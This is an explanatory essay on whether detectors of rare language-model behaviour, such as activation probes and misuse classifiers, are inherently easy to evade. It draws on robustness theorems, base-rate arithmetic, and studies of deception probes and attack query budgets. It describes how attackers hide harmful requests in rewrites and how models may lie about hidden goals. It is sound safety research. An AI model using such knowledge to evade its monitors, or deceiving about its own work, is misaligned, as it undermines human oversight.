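# Are detectors of rare model behaviours inherently easy to evade?

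## What it means for a detector of rare behaviour to be easy to evade

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and coding agents, attach detectors to them. A detector is any rule that reads a model's input, output or internal state and flags it or doesn't. Developers want these detectors to flag rare events, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or a model lying about its own work. Theorems from high-dimensional geometry imply that most members of any small set of strings are a few changes away from strings outside it, which seems to be a problem for all such detectors. Whether this makes detectors of rare behaviour easy to evade, however well they are built, depends on what one means by "rare", "close" and "evade".

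Google DeepMind's detector for cyber misuse is a typical case. It looks for requests for hacking help among the prompts that people send to Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini breaks a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, on the way to a reply. A probe is a small classifier that reads those activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare several designs, of which the linear probe is the simplest. It takes the activation vector x of each token at one layer in the middle of the model, multiplies it by a weight vector w learned in training, and averages the results over the n tokens of the prompt:

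score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene. The probe costs little to run because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Having a second language model of similar ability read every prompt could double the cost.

### Flagged sets, distances and margins

A detector's flagged set is the set of all strings, or all activation vectors, on which it fires, including strings that nobody has ever typed. Raising the detector's threshold shrinks this set.

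Saying how near a flagged string is to the edge of that set requires a measure of distance. *CERT-ED* (2024), a paper on text classifiers with guaranteed resistance to small changes, uses edit distance, which is the smallest number of token deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Hamming distance, which is defined only for strings of equal length, counts the positions at which they differ. It is never smaller than the edit distance and can be much larger. For example, "now delete the log file" and "delete the log file now" differ at all five positions, so their Hamming distance is five. Their edit distance is two, because deleting "now" from the front and inserting it at the end turns the first phrase into the second.

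The margin of a flagged item is its distance to the nearest unflagged one. For a linear probe that reads a single activation vector x and fires when w·x exceeds a threshold t, the margin is (w·x − t)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. There is no such formula for strings, and finding a string's margin may require searching through an enormous number of edited versions. A string can also have a large margin when its activation vector has a small one, because the nearest unflagged vector may be one that no string produces.

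### Rare by count and rare in use

A set of strings is rare by count if it makes up a small share of all possible strings. For example, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, strings of 100 characters that use only the 26 letters and the space. Few of these are readable English, because English is predictable. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes how a language model can approach near certainty about the next character in long passages. Even if a writer always had four equally good choices for the next character, which is a generous estimate, there would be only about 10⁶⁰ readable texts, or one in every 10⁸³ strings. A detector that fired on every readable English text would therefore have a flagged set that is rare by count, even though it would fire constantly in ordinary use.

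A behaviour is rare in use if it occurs in a small share of the traffic that a system receives or produces. OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months. The trade news site IT Brief UK reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of agent runs, which is at most roughly one in ten thousand. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

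Inputs can also be common by count but rare in use. A filter that fires on random keyboard-mashing flags nearly all possible strings but hardly ever fires in practice. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) makes a similar point about images. An image with randomly chosen pixel values looks like static, so any class that fills a large part of the space of images must contain a great deal of static. The geometric theorems concern rarity by count, while users and reviewers notice rarity in use.

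### Nearby, still bad, and findable

People who call a detector easy to evade may be making any of three claims:

- an unflagged string lies within a few edits of the flagged one;
- that unflagged string still has the property that the detector's makers wanted to catch;
- someone can find that string at a cost they can afford.

Evasion means reaching an unflagged item that still has the bad property, so showing that an unflagged item is nearby is not enough to establish it. For example, a detector of dangerous household advice might fire on the sentence "You should mix bleach with ammonia". Inserting "not" after "should" turns the advice into a safety warning, so the detector is right to stop firing, and the edit is not an evasion. Even a perfect detector therefore has a margin of one on this sentence, an edit distance of one word, so a small margin alone is not evidence of a defect. Replacing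 "mix" with "combine" in the original is also a one-word edit, but the advice remains as dangerous as before, and a detector that misses it has failed.

Dai and Gifford apply the same idea to human vision. They imagine a person in a room who labels the images that appear on a screen but leaves images of static unlabelled. If the unlabelled images make up at least half of all possible images, the bound applies to this person as it does to any computer program. For most labelled images of n by n pixels, changing a number of pixels proportional to n, out of n², is then enough to produce an unlabelled one. The change can erase what made the image meaningful, and a machine that matched human judgement should change its answer too.

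Conversely, a detector with a large margin may still be evadable, because an attacker's changes need not be small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes changes that preserve content from changes that are small. An attacker can conspicuously alter the background of a picture of a digit, or draw a line across it, without changing which digit it shows. In text, a full rewrite of a request may share almost no words with the original and still have the same meaning.

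Researchers have to check separately that the bad property survives an attempt at evasion. When Kramár and colleagues tested their probes, they had a Gemini model rewrite each attack prompt as a narrative with the attack hidden inside it. Such a rewrite can accidentally make a malicious prompt harmless, so they used an automatic rater to verify that the model's response was harmful.

The check is harder still for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, so deciding whether a transcript contains it requires deciding what the model believed and wanted. One of the paper's examples is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but the model may be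 giving them by trained reflex, without aiming to make her believe anything.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) narrows the target to statements that the model itself believes to be false. Even then, the text alone may not show whether a statement is a lie. The paper compares two models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal, that both denied having one particular goal. The denial was a lie from one model and true from the other. A probe that read the models' activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, on transcripts with the same structure. In a case like this, whether a string "still has the bad property" depends partly on which model produced it, so it cannot be determined from a distance between strings.

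A harmful prompt can have an unflagged version that is hard to find. Suppose that a flagged prompt of 200 tokens has a harmful, unflagged version five substitutions away, and that the model's vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens. There are about 10³³ ways to make five substitutions, far too many to try blindly. Real attackers guide their search, and the number of attempts they need depends on what they can see and how well they use it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, ran two automated attackers against the same language model, with the same 100 harmful objectives. One needed a budget of 30 queries per objective to get the model to comply with half of them, and the other needed 131.

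A common definition of robustness ignores how much effort evasion takes. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) scores a classifier by its answer on the worst permitted alteration of each sentence, but notes that a real adversary may be able to query the classifier only a few times. A detector can therefore score badly in the worst case and still stop most people who try to evade it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), a study of inputs altered to make a classifier err, calls its title question ill-posed because the limits on robustness depend on the data, the strength of the adversary and the measure of distance.

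### Why designers keep the flagged set small

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 10 are bad. Its detector catches 90% of bad exchanges and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless exchange in a thousand. It will raise 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct.

In general, if a share b of the traffic is bad, the detector catches a share r of it, and the false-alarm rate is f, then the share of flags that are right is

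br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, f governs the result. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% in the example adds a single true flag. Lowering the false-alarm rate does far more:

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

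Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language model researchers did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them traces of intruders. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be correct even if the system caught every intrusion, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to the alarms. For two in three alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.001%.

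The figure of 10 bad exchanges in a million is illustrative, and the true share varies by service. But developers treat false alarms as the tighter constraint. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when choosing a threshold, because attacks are rare. They tolerated more false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Anthropic's classifiers against misuse, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 from its Claude service, or about 19 conversations. Developers can also let a detector that uses little compute fire fairly often and have one that uses more compute review what it flags. The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does this, with a linear probe as its first stage.

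Published scores may not show how a detector performs under this constraint. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no service could use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to spot false claims in AI agents' reports, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. The probe caught all 37 deceptive runs in the test at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only about 57% of them at 2% and 19% at 1%.

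Those false-alarm rates are also per turn, and the agents' runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would falsely flag about 15% of honest runs of that length at least once. Anyone who publishes a detector for rare behaviour should therefore report its catch rate at several low false-alarm rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and state the unit they apply to, such as a turn or a run. Measuring a 0.1% rate well takes many thousands of harmless examples, since a thousand would produce only one false alarm on average.

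All this pushes designers towards a small flagged set. They directly reduce the share of traffic on which the detector fires. This will often make the flagged set a small fraction of all possible strings too, because the texts designers want to catch are readable, and readable texts are a vanishingly small fraction of all strings. But a detector that rarely fires on traffic could still fire often on gibberish, and hardly anyone checks how often a probe does so.

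Geometry is relevant when a set is small by count. Isoperimetry is the study of how little boundary a set of a given size can have. In the plane, a circle has the least, so a fence around one square kilometre of land must be at least 3.54 kilometres long. Among long strings, even the least possible boundary is very large, and most of a small set lies close to it. But "most" here gives every string in the set equal weight, whether it is gibberish or a sentence that people write. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that this kind of argument does not apply to the natural examples if they all lie far from the boundary.

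## The counting argument: most members of a small set of strings lie near its edge

The most general theorem about small sets of strings comes from research on images. *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers* (Dai and Gifford, 2023), the conference version of a 2021 paper, proves that no image classifier can keep most of the images in a small class far from the class's edge. The proof treats an image as a string of pixel values, so it also applies to strings of letters or tokens.

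Take any set S that holds at most half of all strings of length n over some alphabet. For every number c above zero, the share of S's members that lie more than c√n + 2 substitutions from the nearest string outside S is less than

2e^(−2c²)

The bound does not depend on the size of the alphabet or on how S was defined. S could be the set of strings flagged by a neural network, a list of banned phrases or a panel of human reviewers. The bound also holds when S is small, whereas related theorems that start from a detector's errors do not rule out a very small class that is hard to leave.

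For example, if n is 10,000 tokens, the length of a long article, and c is 1.5, then c√n + 2 is 152 and 2e^(−4.5) is about 0.022. So about 98% of the members of any such set lie within 152 substitutions, or about 1.5% of the tokens, of a string outside it. The same bound holds for edit distance, which never exceeds Hamming distance.

The bound is a smaller fraction of the text for longer strings, because √n grows more slowly than n. At 100 tokens, the same 98% lie within 17 substitutions of a string outside the set, or a sixth of the text. At a million tokens, they lie within 1,502 substitutions, or 0.15% of the text. By comparison, two random strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens differ at almost every position.

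### How the proof works

The first step is to treat the strings as a network, in which each string is a point and a line joins any two strings that differ at exactly one position. The Hamming distance between two strings is then the number of lines on the shortest path between them. With 10,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each string has about 500 million immediate neighbours.

The second step uses a result by L. H. Harper about how much a set grows when you add its neighbours. For binary strings, Harper found the sets that grow the least. These include the Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most w ones (Barber and Erde, 2017, *Isoperimetry in integer lattices*). *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (Räty, 2018) gives the result in the form needed here, for adding everything within t steps at once. The problem is harder for larger alphabets,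 where Harper approximated it by a continuous one.

Dai and Gifford use a version of Harper's result that covers every alphabet and states its bound in terms of coin tosses. Let U(r) be the probability of at most r heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If a set makes up a share U(r) of all strings, then the set and everything within k steps of it make up at least U(r + k), for whichever p makes this smallest. The coin tosses come from the binary case, where the set of strings with at most r ones makes up a share equal to the probability of at most r heads in n fair tosses, and expanding that set by k steps gives all the strings with at most r + k ones.

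The third step is to work out how much bigger U(r + k) is than U(r). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the number of heads is likely to stray from its average. The chance that it falls t or more below the average is at most e^(−2t²/n). From this, Dai and Gifford derive that whenever U(r) is at most one half,

U(r − k) / U(r) ≤ 2e^(−2(k − 1)²/n)

The factor of 2 comes from dividing by U at the median, which is at least one half. Subtracting 1 from k allows for the median and the average differing by up to one. So expanding a set by k steps multiplies its size by at least ½e^(2(k − 1)²/n), as long as the expanded set contains at most half of all strings. With k = c√n + 2, this factor is greater than ½e^(2c²).

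The last step is a proof by contradiction. Let S′ be the deep members of S, those that no k substitutions can take outside. Suppose that S′ made up a share of 2e^(−2c²) of S or more. Expand S′ by k steps. Everything this adds is still in S, by the definition of S′. But the expanded set has more than ½e^(2c²) times as many strings as S′, and so more strings than S itself. This is impossible, so S′ must be smaller than supposed. (The 2021 text prints a factor of 2 where this step needs ½, but the conclusion holds with either.)

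Dai and Gifford also prove a version for lists of real numbers between 0 and 1, which fill a cube with one dimension per number. If a set takes up at most half of the cube's volume, less than 2e^(−c²/2) of the set lies more than a straight-line distance c from the outside, however many dimensions there are. So at least about 98% of it lies within a distance of 3 from the outside. For comparison, two random points in a cube with 10,000 dimensions are about 41 apart. This version is closer to what a probe does, since a probe reads lists of numbers. But it gives equal weight to every point in the cube, including any that no text would produce.

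### Smaller sets have less room inside

The bound of 2e^(−2c²) is the same for a set that holds half of all strings and a set that holds one in a million, because Dai and Gifford calculate it for the half-size case and apply it to all smaller sets. Their proof also shows that the ratio U(r − k)/U(r) shrinks as r does, so smaller sets have an even smaller share of deep members.

Among strings of 10,000 binary digits, the number of ones averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. Roughly half of all strings have fewer than 5,000 ones, and these form a Hamming ball. Members more than 50 substitutions from the outside have fewer than about 4,950 ones, which is more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16% of all strings are that far below, or 32% of the ball, so the other 68% of the ball lies within 50 substitutions of the outside.

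The Hamming ball that holds one string in a million contains the strings with at most about 4,762 ones, which is 4.75 standard deviations below the average. A member more than 50 substitutions from any string outside the ball must have a count at least 5.75 standard deviations below the average, and only about four strings in a billion do. They make up 0.4% of the ball, so over 99% of its members are within 50 substitutions of a string outside it.

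| Share of all strings in the ball | Members within 50 substitutions of the outside | Substitutions that suffice for half the members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 68% | about 34 |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | about 12 |
| 1 in a million | 99.6% | about 7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.95% | about 5 |

By Harper's theorem, no other set of the same size has fewer members near its edge than these balls do. The general bound is much looser. For strings of this length, it stays above 100% until the distance reaches about 61 substitutions, so it rules nothing out at shorter distances.

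Most sets have a larger boundary than a Hamming ball of the same size. Keevash and Long (2018), in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*, proved that any set of binary strings whose boundary is close to the minimum must itself be close to a Hamming ball. The set of all strings that begin with a particular sequence of 20 digits has a different shape. It also holds about one string in a million, but changing any one of the first 20 digits takes a member out of the set. A filter that looks for an exact phrase in a fixed place has a flagged set like this. Making the phrase longer makes the filter fire less often, but its margin is still one substitution.

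### A detector that reaches the limit

Dai and Gifford also show that their √n cannot be replaced by anything that grows much more slowly. Their example is a simple classifier that adds up all the values in an image, each between 0 and 1, and checks whether the total is below half of the maximum. Changing one value moves the total by at most 1, so an image whose total is 30 below the threshold needs at least 30 changes to cross it. The totals of random images typically differ from the threshold by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of values, so most members of the class are roughly that far from the edge.

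For a string of n values, their calculation guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − 4c of the class stays in the class after any c√n − 2 changes. With 10,000 values and c = 0.1, at least 60% of members can withstand 8 changes. The guarantee is loose, because in the binary case about half of the members can withstand 33. The guaranteed 8 is still far below the 152 of the earlier example, but both numbers grow with √n. Showing that most of a detector's flagged set lies within, say, log n edits of an unflagged string therefore requires some further fact about that detector.

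In the binary case, this classifier's smaller class is a Hamming ball. *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) describes Harper's theorem as a discrete counterpart of an inequality for Gaussian space, where points follow a bell curve in every direction. In Gaussian space, the sets with the least boundary are those on one side of a flat plane. A linear probe also flags everything on one side of a flat plane, in activation space. So a threshold on a weighted sum is not inherently fragile, and by this measure it can be the best design available.

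The √n distance in the example doesn't apply to a real probe that averages over tokens, even though the two formulas look alike. Each value in the example contributes separately to the total, but changing one token in a language model's input can change the activations of every token after it, so a single edit may move the probe's score a long way.

### Human judgement obeys the same bound

The theorem holds for any rule that assigns strings to classes, even one applied by a person. In Dai and Gifford's thought experiment, a person in a room labels images and leaves static unlabelled. Most of the images this person labels must lie close to unlabelled ones. The theorem requires every image to have exactly one answer, so a computer stores each answer and returns it if the same image comes up again. Someone could build this system.

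Dai and Gifford connect this to line drawings. A line across a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image covers about 1,000 of its million pixels, which is the scale of change in the theorem. They drew a parachute's outline over a photograph and over random static, and the parachute is recognisable in both. A few well-placed pixels can therefore carry the whole meaning of an image, and removing them removes that meaning.

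Nearly all the images the theorem counts look like static with a faint pattern, so it does not show that the photographs people take are this sensitive. But experiments have found small changes that alter what people see in ordinary images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) worked with handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. For each digit, their program searched for a similar-looking example of a different digit, shifted and rotated it to match, and copied onto the original only the differences that seemed to matter. They showed the results to 40 people. In 55 of 100 cases, at least 70% of those who judged the image agreed on a new digit. The successful changes altered a median of 25 of the 784 pixels.

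*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a similar effect for pictures of objects. When the researchers used standard neural networks to design small changes to a picture, people still saw the same object. When they used networks trained to resist small changes, they found changes within the same size limit that strongly disrupted what people saw, and they could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance. Human vision had seemed stable under small changes partly because researchers had looked for the wrong ones.

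So a detector can classify strings very well even if the distance to the edge is short, and the theorem doesn't show whether the string on the other side is still harmful.

### Why harmful texts can be an exception

The theorem also leaves room for exceptions, and the texts that a detector exists to catch may all be among them.

Suppose someone had a list of every harmful text 1,000 tokens long, and built a detector that fires on every string of that length within 100 edits of any text on the list. Every harmful text would then have a margin of more than 100 edits. The detector would still count as rare, because a rough count shows that it would flag only a vanishing share of all strings of that length.

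*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured how unpredictable English text is to a language model and found an average of 2.56 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens. At that rate, there are about 10¹¹¹² typical English texts of 1,000 tokens, out of about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible strings of that length with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Each edit to a text offers about 100 million options, because there are about 1,000 places to make it and 50,000 tokens to substitute or insert. Fewer than 10⁸¹⁰ strings therefore lie within 100 edits of a given text. Even if every typical English text were harmful, the detector would fire on fewer than one string in 10²⁷⁰⁰. If the true number of typical English texts were the square of the estimated 10¹¹¹², the detector would still fire on fewer than one string in 10¹⁶⁰⁰.

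The theorem holds for this detector. For strings of 1,000 tokens, by the theorem, fewer than one flagged string in 100 million lies more than 100 substitutions from any unflagged string. All the harmful texts are among those few. Nearly all the other flagged strings are near the edge, and they are mostly gibberish. Counting substitutions only, there are about 450,000 times as many strings at a distance of exactly 100 from a given text as at a distance of 99. A string picked at random from the ball around a harmful text is therefore almost certain to have 100 of its tokens replaced with arbitrary ones, and one more substitution takes it outside the ball. Hardly anyone would send such a string, and someone who wants to evade the detector gains little by starting from one.

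A detector that fired on exactly the harmful texts would be impossible to evade, even if all its margins were tiny, because no harmful text would go unflagged. The extra 100 edits are useful because real lists and training data are incomplete. A harmful text missing from the list still sets off the detector if it is within 100 edits of a text on the list.

Nobody has such a list, so this design is not practical. The example only shows that a flagged set can be small and still have wide margins around harmful texts.

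Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove a general version of the same point for continuous data. Suppose that each class falls almost entirely within its own region, and that little of any class lies within a distance 2ε of another class's region. Then a classifier that assigns to each class its region plus a border of width ε withstands nearly all changes of size up to ε. The gap has to be 2ε so that the borders of neighbouring classes don't overlap. A detector that only has to withstand changes to harmful inputs needs a gap of only ε, because the harmless region doesn't need a border.

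Pal and colleagues give an example in which most of a class lies away from its edge. The class occupies a small cap on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, within a distance of 0.1 of a central point. If the class were spread evenly over the cap, nearly all of it would lie near the edge. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, less than one part in 10⁴⁵ would be more than 0.01 from the edge. Pal and colleagues instead make the class increasingly dense towards the centre, so that every distance from the centre is equally likely. This puts 90% of the class more than 0.01 from the edge. A theorem for the sphere that had seemed to rule this out includes the highest density of the data as a factor in its bound. That density is unlimited here, so the bound excludes nothing.

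Pal and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If any classifier withstands changes of size ε on nearly all the data, then at least one class must have nearly all its members in a small region. The volume of that region is the volume the classifier assigns to the class, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Being rare by count is therefore not the handicap that the counting argument makes it seem, because wide margins require some such concentration. But Pal and colleagues do not provide a general method for finding the robust classifier, so a designer may know that one exists and still be unable to build it.

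### The limit set by harmless neighbours

False alarms would be a serious problem for the 100-edit detector in practice, because it would flag every harmless text within 100 edits of a harmful one. For example, a long and otherwise ordinary chemistry answer might contain one dangerous sentence of 20 tokens. Deleting that sentence takes 20 edits and leaves an answer that should pass, but the detector would flag it too. These false alarms matter for texts that people actually write, such as ordinary chemistry answers, but not for corrupted strings that nobody sends.

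The margin a detector can keep around a harmful text is therefore limited by the distance to the nearest harmless text. Tramèr and colleagues define this distance for images as the size of the smallest change that gives an input a different true label. A classifier that keeps the same answer over a greater distance must be wrong about the altered input. They found this failure in a digit classifier proven to resist small changes. On 50 digits that one of them had altered by hand, all within the proof's size limit, the classifier disagreed with human judges 88% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep its original answer even when the alteration had produced a different digit.

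The counting argument puts no limit on this distance. It may be a one-word edit, as with "You should mix bleach with ammonia", or hundreds of edits for a text that is harmful throughout. Researchers have to measure it for each kind of harm, using texts that people and models really produce.

The right number of edits also varies from text to text, so no single number suits a whole detector. Tramèr and colleagues considered whether a better measure of distance could solve this. Under such a measure, each input would be closer to every input that shares its true label than to any input that doesn't. They proved that constructing this measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier for the task.

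## The argument from a detector's errors

The counting argument shows that most members of a small flagged set have an unflagged string nearby, but that string may be harmless. Other theorems start from the inputs a detector misclassifies and show that most inputs are close to one of them. If the misclassified input is a harmful one that the detector misses, changing a nearby input into it evades the detector. These theorems also weight each input by how often it occurs, so gibberish that nobody sends has almost no weight.

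A detector's error region is the set of inputs it misclassifies, including missed bad inputs and false alarms. The region's size is the probability that a random input falls inside it, which is the detector's error rate.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare the error-region definition with two common alternatives. Under the first, an altered input fools a classifier if the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original. Under the second, the answer must differ from the original's true label. By either standard, adding "not" to the advice about mixing bleach with ammonia counts as fooling even a perfect detector, because the detector correctly changes its answer. The error-region definition compares the answer with the true label of the altered input, so a perfect detector has an empty error region and nothing can fool it.

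The definitions can give very different distances. In one of their experiments, each input was a string of 100 random bits, which can represent the presence or absence of 100 features. Suppose an input is bad if it has all of 20 particular features, which is true of about one random string in a million. The training data then almost never contained a bad example, so the learning algorithm kept its starting rule, which fires only if all 100 features are present. A random string already has about half of the features, so making the classifier fire takes about 50 changes. Reaching an error takes only about 10, because adding the missing 10 of the 20 features creates a bad input on which the classifier doesn't fire.

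Those 10 changes turn a harmless input into a bad one. An attacker who already has a bad input that the detector flags may need a very different number of changes to evade the detector.

### Rare errors on a high-dimensional sphere

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first titled *Adversarial Spheres*) studies a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on, which it could do perfectly by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

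They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. Next they searched for errors. Starting from a random point on the inner sphere, their program took small steps in whichever direction most increased the network's error, and returned to the sphere after each step, so every point it visited belonged to the inner sphere. On average, the nearest error found was 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

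The explanation is an isoperimetric theorem for the sphere. Among all error regions of a given size, the one that is farthest from the other points on average is a cap, meaning all the points within some distance of a pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one puts the poles. A cap that covers even a small share of the surface has to extend almost to the equator, which brings it close to nearly everything else. Gilmer and colleagues estimate the largest possible average distance as

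Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) / √n

where ε is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the number of standard deviations above average that a bell curve exceeds with probability ε. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives 0.23. Doubling the second distance would require an error rate of about one in 10²⁵.

This limit applies to any classifier for the task. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit.

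Errors can also be too rare for testing to reveal. One of the designs can represent the perfect rule, and it learned a perfect solution when given unlimited training points. When trained on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, and its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. Yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs, so there were still errors an attacker could find.

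Real data can leave more room for errors to be farther from typical inputs at the same error rate. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. They also trained an ordinary network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, much closer than its error rate required.

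### The general theorem

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to any distribution with concentration of measure, the property that nearly every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. The paper measures this property with a concentration function, α(b), which is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than a distance b from a set containing at least half of the probability. If α(b) is small even for short distances, the distribution is highly concentrated.

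Suppose the error region has probability ε, and ε is greater than α(b₁) for some distance b₁. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b₁ from every error would make up at least half of the total. Expanding that set by b₁ would cover at least 1 − α(b₁) of the probability, which is more than 1 − ε, so the expanded set would overlap the error region. Some input in the original set would then be within b₁ of an error, which is a contradiction.

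The inputs within b₁ of an error now have at least half of the total probability. Expanding this set by a further distance b₂ leaves out inputs with total probability at most α(b₂). All other inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

This proof does not depend on how the detector works, and Mahloujifar and colleagues note that any undesired event can replace "error". The theorem covers points on a sphere, points that follow a bell curve in every direction, random permutations, and strings whose symbols are independent of each other.

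Diochnos and colleagues worked out the case of random bits using Harper's theorem, which also underlies the counting argument. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of n random bits, then at least 99% of strings are within 3.04√n bit changes of a string it gets wrong. For long strings the figure falls to 2.34√n, which is 234 changes for 10,000 bits.

### The bound for strings of tokens

McDiarmid's inequality gives a similar bound for tokens, provided that the tokens in an input are independent. If a quantity depends on n independent tokens and changes by at most 1 when one token changes, the probability that it falls t or more below its average is at most e^(−2t²/n). The same bound applies to the probability that it rises t or more above its average.

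Let the quantity be the Hamming distance from an input to the nearest error, and let a be its average. Substituting one token changes this distance by at most 1, so the inequality applies. Inside the error region the distance is zero, which is a below the average. The probability of the error region, ε, is therefore at most e^(−2a²/n). Rearranging this gives

a ≤ √(n/2) · √ln(1/ε)

So the average input is no farther than this from an error. By the other half of McDiarmid's inequality, all but a share δ of inputs are at most √(n/2) · √ln(1/δ) farther away than the average. Adding the two distances shows that all but a share δ of inputs lie within

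√(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ))

substitutions of an error, and so within the same number of edits.

For inputs of 1,000 tokens, an error rate of one in a million and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 131 edits. Making errors a million times rarer would raise the bound only to about 166.

### What the bound says about rare bad inputs

Suppose that one input in a million is bad. A guarantee about 99% of inputs leaves out 1% of them, which is 10,000 times the number of bad inputs. Every bad input could be among those left out, so the figure of 131 edits, which describes ordinary and nearly all harmless traffic, doesn't measure how far a flagged bad input is from a missed one.

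For the bound to cover most bad inputs, δ has to be smaller than their share of traffic. The error region should also contain only the bad inputs that the detector misses, because false alarms don't help anyone evade the detector. If the detector catches 99% of bad inputs, the missed ones make up one input in 100 million, so ε = 10⁻⁸. Setting δ = 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the bad inputs' share of traffic, gives a bound of about 186 edits. At least 90% of bad inputs are then within that distance of one that the detector misses.

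| Length in tokens | Bound for 99% of all inputs (ε = 10⁻⁶) | Bound for 90% of bad inputs (ε = 10⁻⁸) | Second bound as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 59 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 131 | 186 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 415 | 587 | 5.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,311 | 1,857 | 1.9% |

A bound of 186 edits in 1,000 tokens is not very alarming, because changing almost a fifth of a text can change its subject, and the theorem does not require the missed input to serve the attacker's original purpose. For example, the nearest missed input to a request for ransomware might be a request for a phishing email. At 100,000 tokens, the length of a long agent transcript, the bound is less than 2% of the text, but 1,857 edits are still enough to insert a new request.

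The detector's miss rate is also more worrying than the distance calculated from it. If a detector misses 1% of bad inputs, someone who sends 100 different ones will get one past it on average, without editing any of them.

But the bound is only an upper limit, so it offers no reassurance either. The nearest missed input could be a single word away.

An attacker would also have to find an input that the detector misses. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds an error within a distance proportional to √(n · ln(1/(εδ))), which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The algorithm goes through the input one position at a time and estimates how much each choice affects the chance of ending in the error region. It needs to sample from the input distribution and check whether any given string is an error. To make that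 check, an attacker would need to know both whether the detector fires and whether the string is really harmful.

The algorithm's running time is at most a fixed power of n/(εδ). That is a strong result in theory, but n/(εδ) is 10¹⁸ in the example with 186 edits, so the guarantee is of little practical use. Etesami and colleagues also prove that some simpler strategies, such as choosing all the queries in advance, need exponentially many queries. Attackers who exploit a weakness of a particular detector may need far fewer.

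### Classes that are too small for the theorem

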